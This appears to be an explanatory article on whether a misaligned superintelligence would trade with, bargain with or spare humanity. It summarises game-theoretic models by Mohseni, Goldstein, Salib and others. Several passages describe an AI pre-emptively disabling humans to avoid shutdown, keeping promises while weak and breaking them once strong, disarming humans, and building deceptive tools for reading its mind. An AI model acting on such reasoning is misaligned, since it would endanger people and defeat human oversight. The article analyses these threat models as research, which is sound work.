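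People who think trade would not protect humans often cite horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out. Their decline therefore doesn't show that trade fails to protect those who take part in it. Humans own property and can refuse to work, so their situation would resemble the horses' only if a superintelligence could take those advantages away.

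Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes a common objection to the hope that an AI would trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. The objection assumes that ants are too weak to have anything we couldn't simply take. Grace argues that ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or mend cracks we can't reach, and that we can't force them to do this work. Grace guesses that a million ants would clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

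Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. An AI could tell us these things, and it would not need to convey its most advanced ideas to do so. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a useful bargain with ants. That bargain would be more like an eviction than a sale, but the ants would still be better off than if we poisoned them.

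Critics answer that even an ant that could talk would be unable to plan a job or understand why it mattered, and that humans might be just as limited as employees of a superintelligence. Grace partly anticipates this, noting that ants may lack the concepts or memory to keep an agreement. She also concedes that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, though she thinks this could happen well after AI becomes very powerful.

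Yudkowsky and Soares expect that human help will stop improving an AI's results in almost every kind of work. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they use chess as an early example. A human working with a chess program plays better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. They also consider the suggestion that an AI would value humans for their different perspective, and argue that it could design a far more varied set of minds that would need less energy.

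Dogs are a harder case for Grace, because they can understand commands and rewards and do useful work. People still own them, decide which ones breed, and kill many strays. Even honeybees have something like a bargain with humans, but beekeepers choose their queens and replace the honey they take with cheaper syrup. Humans could propose better terms than a dog can, but an AI would have a selfish reason to accept them only if refusing would leave it worse off.

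### How much would an AI have to need us?

Aydin Mohseni has worked out how much it would have to cost. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a fixed stock of resources that humans and an AI divide between them. The model uses four quantities:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it depends on humans completely, and at 1 it does not need them at all.
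- *x*ₕ is the share of resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- *x̄* is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure running. If humans get less, the AI's productivity falls to *θ*.
- *γ* is the harm that humans can inflict on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help.

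Call that maximum output 1. If the AI leaves humans a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − *x*. If it takes everything and does without them, it produces *θ*. An AI that does not care about humans gains from a deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will give up less than 1 − *θ*. Humans are better off than before AI only if they get more than *x*ₕ, and they can keep working only if they get at least *x̄*. Both sides can therefore gain from exchange only if

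*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

This condition does not depend on the AI's raw capability. If the AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without human help, its choice about whether to use that help stays the same.

To see what the condition requires, suppose AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's calculations, human welfare from a share *x* of resources is 1 − e^(−*sx*). Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so they can match their old welfare with a share of 1/*s*. The results below assume that *x̄* is no higher than *x*ₕ.

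| *s* | *x*ₕ | Both sides can gain from exchange if *θ* is below | Harm humans must be able to inflict if *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | more than 33% of output |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | more than 20% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | more than 1% |

In the middle row, if the AI could keep 70% of its productivity without us, any human share between 0.2 and 0.3 would benefit both sides. If it could keep 90%, it would give up at most 0.1, which would leave humans with about 62% of the welfare they had before AI. Humans would still contribute something, and comparative advantage would still hold. But as Mohseni points out, comparative advantage implies only that *θ* is below 1, while humans need 1 − *θ* to be greater than *x*ₕ.

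Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their pre-AI welfare. An AI with all the bargaining power could offer them only that half, provided it was enough to keep them working, and they would do no better by refusing. This is true even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values and found that the condition for a good deal held in 62% of them, but that humans ended up better off with an AI that didn't care about them in only 37%. These figures reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

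If several AIs want the same human partners, they will bid up the human share, but never above 1 − *θ*. If several groups of humans can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another until each gets only its outside option. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control something the AI needs, such as computing. They stay better off than before AI until *θ* passes 0.92, but when *θ* is 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to care about them to stay better off. The difference arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

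The ability to harm the AI gives humans a second kind of leverage. If they can inflict damage *γ*, the most the AI will give up rises from 1 − *θ* to 1 − *θ* + *γ*. When the AI is fully independent of humans, the most it will give up is *γ*, so in the middle row humans must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. A fixed amount of damage also matters less as the AI grows. Sabotage that would destroy a quarter of its output today would destroy only 2.5% once it produced ten times as much. Mohseni does not count a peace that rests on threats alone as mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist. As in Saklakov's model, the AI would also have a reason to disarm them.

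Mohseni assumes without proof that independence rises with capability and that *γ* falls. New jobs for humans might keep appearing, in which case *θ* might never reach 1. The bottom row is also more favorable to the argument than Mohseni's conclusions might suggest. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need to supply only slightly more than 1% of the AI's productivity to be able to match their old welfare. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Much therefore depends on whether human needs would shrink faster than human usefulness, which nobody knows.

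Thompson argues that an AI with no need for humans would have little reason to steal from them. In Mohseni's model, this holds only if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, in which case humans lose nothing when cooperation ends. But an AI with an open-ended goal could get humans' resources without a war by outbidding them for land and energy, as Smith feared.

### Kept for use or spared out of care

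Mohseni distinguishes relationships that depend on the AI caring about humans from those that would benefit both sides even if it didn't. Biology has many lasting partnerships between very unequal partners, but they offer little reassurance that the second kind would last. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, have survived partly because the cells need them. When the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondrion had done, it lost the mitochondrion. Domesticated animals have lasted too, but mostly because people control their breeding.

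Self-interest would give a superintelligence a reason to support humans only while they are useful, and only as many as it needs. A farmer who feeds a horse only because it pulls a plough will stop when a tractor does the job more cheaply, while one who cares about the horse will keep feeding it after it is too old to work. Both horses may look equally secure while they can work, so we could not infer from an AI's good treatment of useful people how it would treat them later. A superintelligence that needed a few thousand human specialists would have no selfish reason to support eight billion people.

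## Could a deal made early bind a superintelligence later?

Even if a superintelligence would have no reason to bargain once it was strong enough, perhaps humans could reach an agreement with it while it was still weak. One reason to expect an agreement is that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some way to divide it that leaves both better off than a war would.

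Political scientists have a simple model of this, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose an AI and humanity both want a stock of resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. On average the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These are their outside options. Both sides prefer peace if humans get a share between

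(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) and 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

A settlement is possible in every row, but once the AI is certain to win, humans can get at most what the war would have destroyed. The limit is the same in Mohseni's model for an AI that doesn't need humans.

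Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize and favours faster AI development, argues that a misaligned AI would be more likely to negotiate than to fight because war is wasteful. He doesn't think this is guaranteed. If AI transforms the world this century, he puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%. He has also suggested that people might be well off even with a very small share of all resources.

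Critics who accept that an AI would negotiate still doubt that the terms would be good for humans. One hundredth of a percent of the Earth's land is about the size of Northern Ireland. Eight billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would need about 4% of the land just to live on, and farming now takes up about a third of all land. AI might eventually let people live well on much less. But an AI that wanted to expand into space would probably value the Earth's resources most at the start, when any delay would slow all its later growth. People would also need those resources most at that time.

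### A promise made before the balance shifts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational opponents sometimes fight because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or because neither can trust the other's promises. He found a third explanation, that the two sides can't divide what they both want, less convincing. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AI. The lack of trust, which Fearon called a commitment problem, is the hardest to dismiss, because an AI's power could grow quickly after it made a promise.

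A two-round example shows why. Each round has resources worth 1 to divide. A war in the first round destroys 20% of the resources in both rounds, and the winner keeps the rest. Humans have an 80% chance of winning in the first round, but the AI would be certain to win in the second. If humans fight in the first round, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per round, or 1.28 in total, and the AI can expect 0.32.

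Humans and the AI would both do better with a lasting split that gave humans 0.7 and the AI 0.3 in each round, for totals of 1.4 and 0.6. But in the second round the AI could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.3, and humans would get at most 0.2. Even if the AI gave humans everything in the first round, their total would be 1.2, less than the 1.28 they can expect from fighting at once. The AI also loses from being unable to make a promise that humans could believe.

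Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind the commitment problems Fearon described, including wars to stop a rival's rise and disputes over things that would make their owner stronger. In such models the weaker but rising side usually prefers to wait. It has an interest in keeping the peace while its power grows, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*. An AI that planned to break a deal later would therefore keep it for now, as an honest AI would, so humans could learn little from its good record.

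Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe with AI because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, can gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve other AIs. He draws on work suggesting that rational sides can often avoid war by repeatedly adjusting the terms if power shifts gradually. That would help keep the peace but wouldn't preserve the original deal. Humans would give up a little more each time, until they had only what the bottom rows of the table allow.

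Some of the most obvious deals would shift the balance of power. An AI that humans allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger at the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would make it weaker. Goldstein compares disputes over such deals to the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that would have given a military advantage to whichever country held it.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of victory at 90% while humans put their own at 60%, and war would destroy 20% of the resources, the AI will demand at least 0.72 of the total and humans at least 0.48. Those demands add up to 1.2, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs have never fought a war. A superintelligence might judge the odds very well, but it would still have to convince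 humans, and it might not want to reveal what it could do. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but even very smart agents have to choose their strategies before they know everything.

Goldstein adds that humans have often kept wars limited by respecting boundaries that matter to both sides, such as the line between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, in which case it would lack this reason to spare ours. His suggestions include limiting how quickly AI abilities grow and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica.

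He is writing about AIs with roughly human-level power. He says bargaining models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. He is therefore warning about the period before superintelligence, when humans would still have enough power to bargain.

### Why many small trades might work better

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have also proposed a way to make peace more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026, they argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them.

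Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI misaligned has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the law would support the company. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to disable humans first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with invented payoffs, listing the AI's first. "Attack" means permanently disabling the other side, and an attack by humans includes shutting the AI down.

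| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

Giving the AI only a right not to be harmed might seem to solve this. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they could no longer delete it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that submits with this right in place gets a payoff of 1,500, and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

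But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share when humans exploited an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, so no right of this kind could work. The right also takes a point from humans for every point it gives the AI, so the AI would have reason to fear that humans would revoke it when it became inconvenient.

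A contract in which both sides promised peace would fail for a different reason. If the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. The same is true if humans broke it by destroying the AI. But a court could enforce an ordinary sale, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, because the court would still exist if one side failed to deliver.

In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 points, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. These totals produce a new payoff table.

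| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Neither side has to trust a promise of peace, because each expects future trade to be worth more than a war. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. This gives the argument some support, but neither group could replace the other with machines.

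Peace and mutual attack are both still stable outcomes. A side that expects to be attacked earns 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that humans will attack, it can expect 3,000 from attacking, so it will trade only if peaceful trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

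The model also weights earlier and later trades equally. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this holds only for a very patient AI. By the earlier formula for permanent cooperation, 3 / (1 − *w*), endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000. The patience required may be less demanding than it sounds, since an AI might make thousands of trades a day.

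A more serious problem is the assumption that the winner of a war earns nothing afterwards. If an AI could earn 2 points a round on its own after seizing everything, trade would need 5,000 rounds to match the payoff from war, instead of 1,667. If the AI could earn 3 points a round, trade would never catch up, as in the repeated game with a much stronger player.

Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. If the first AIs that humans consider for rights are this powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would have to win with almost no losses, before humans could destroy the things it wanted, and gain nothing from human work, even through comparative advantage. Some superintelligences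 might not meet both conditions. So that an AI would lose a lot by attacking, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over.

They also acknowledge that an AI might use its rights to buy the power that makes cooperation unnecessary. They propose attaching duties to those rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, require it to disclose how it uses its computing power, and set higher penalties for violations that would do more to help it escape control. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so fines could deter it as they deter companies. But this works only while the AI can't defy the courts. If it becomes able to defy them, and trade no longer benefits it, the earlier contracts give it no reason to remain peaceful.

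### Agreement between minds that can read each other

Some agents might keep a bargain without any prospect of future trade or punishment. In 1985 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described "superrational" players, who know that they all reason in the same way. If two of them play a single prisoner's dilemma, they will make the same choice. With the payoffs from the start of this article, each will get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they don't, so cooperating is better. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

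The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, turned a similar idea into computer programs. In a 2014 paper, they studied programs that could read each other's code before playing. One of them, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It defects against a program that always defects, but two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code is completely different.

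Two FairBots with enough time to search for proofs will cooperate, rather than each waiting forever for the other to commit itself. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of *P*, each program can find it and will cooperate, which makes *P* true. So one can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

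Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to run on formal proofs, but they think two superintelligences could achieve something similar by examining each other's minds. The two AIs could also build a third that both understood and trusted, and gradually hand power to it. Humans couldn't take part because they would have to predict from a young AI how it would behave once it became far more capable.

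Suppose a laboratory knows that a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI. That AI offers to protect humanity if the laboratory lets it become a superintelligence first. Both would benefit from an honest deal, and the AI might be able to bind itself to keep its promise. But humans couldn't tell whether it had done so, was lying, or was wrong about what it would later want. The AI might offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't know whether it had designed the tools to deceive them.

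Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a deal to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer should pay $8,000 only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones may have to turn down an honest salesman. Salesmen who can recognise such a buyer also have a reason to offer broken cars.

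The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but exploits some programs that would cooperate regardless. Humans could be exploited in a similar way if they would release an AI whether or not it was going to keep its promise, because the promise would then give it no reason to help them later. A weaker AI might make the promise sincerely, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its far more capable successor would feel bound by it, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

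Their objection depends on how well humans can understand AI, which could improve. They accept that a binding deal is possible in theory if people could predict what an AI would become, and that weaker AIs may keep deals. Humans could therefore still pay an AI for useful work, such as safety research, if it delivered the work while they could check it and withhold payment. But humans couldn't safely use such a deal to secure good treatment after the AI had become too strong for them to punish.

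Even so, some people hope that better decision theories would make a superintelligence generous. Will Eden, for example, suggested that a paperclip-making AI might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (writing as So8res) calls it a common confusion to think that agents who follow such theories are friendly to one another. FairBot is a counterexample, since it cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with it.

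Soares has critics, including the forum writer Noosphere89. Another reply to Soares is that an AI might spare humans as part of an unspoken bargain with distant agents who reason as it does and care what happens to us. This would not require an unusual decision theory, since many recommend cooperating with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. But the AI would then be bargaining with those agents rather than with humans. It would need reason to believe that they exist, that they want humans spared, and that cooperating with them is worth more to it than whatever it would give up by sparing us.
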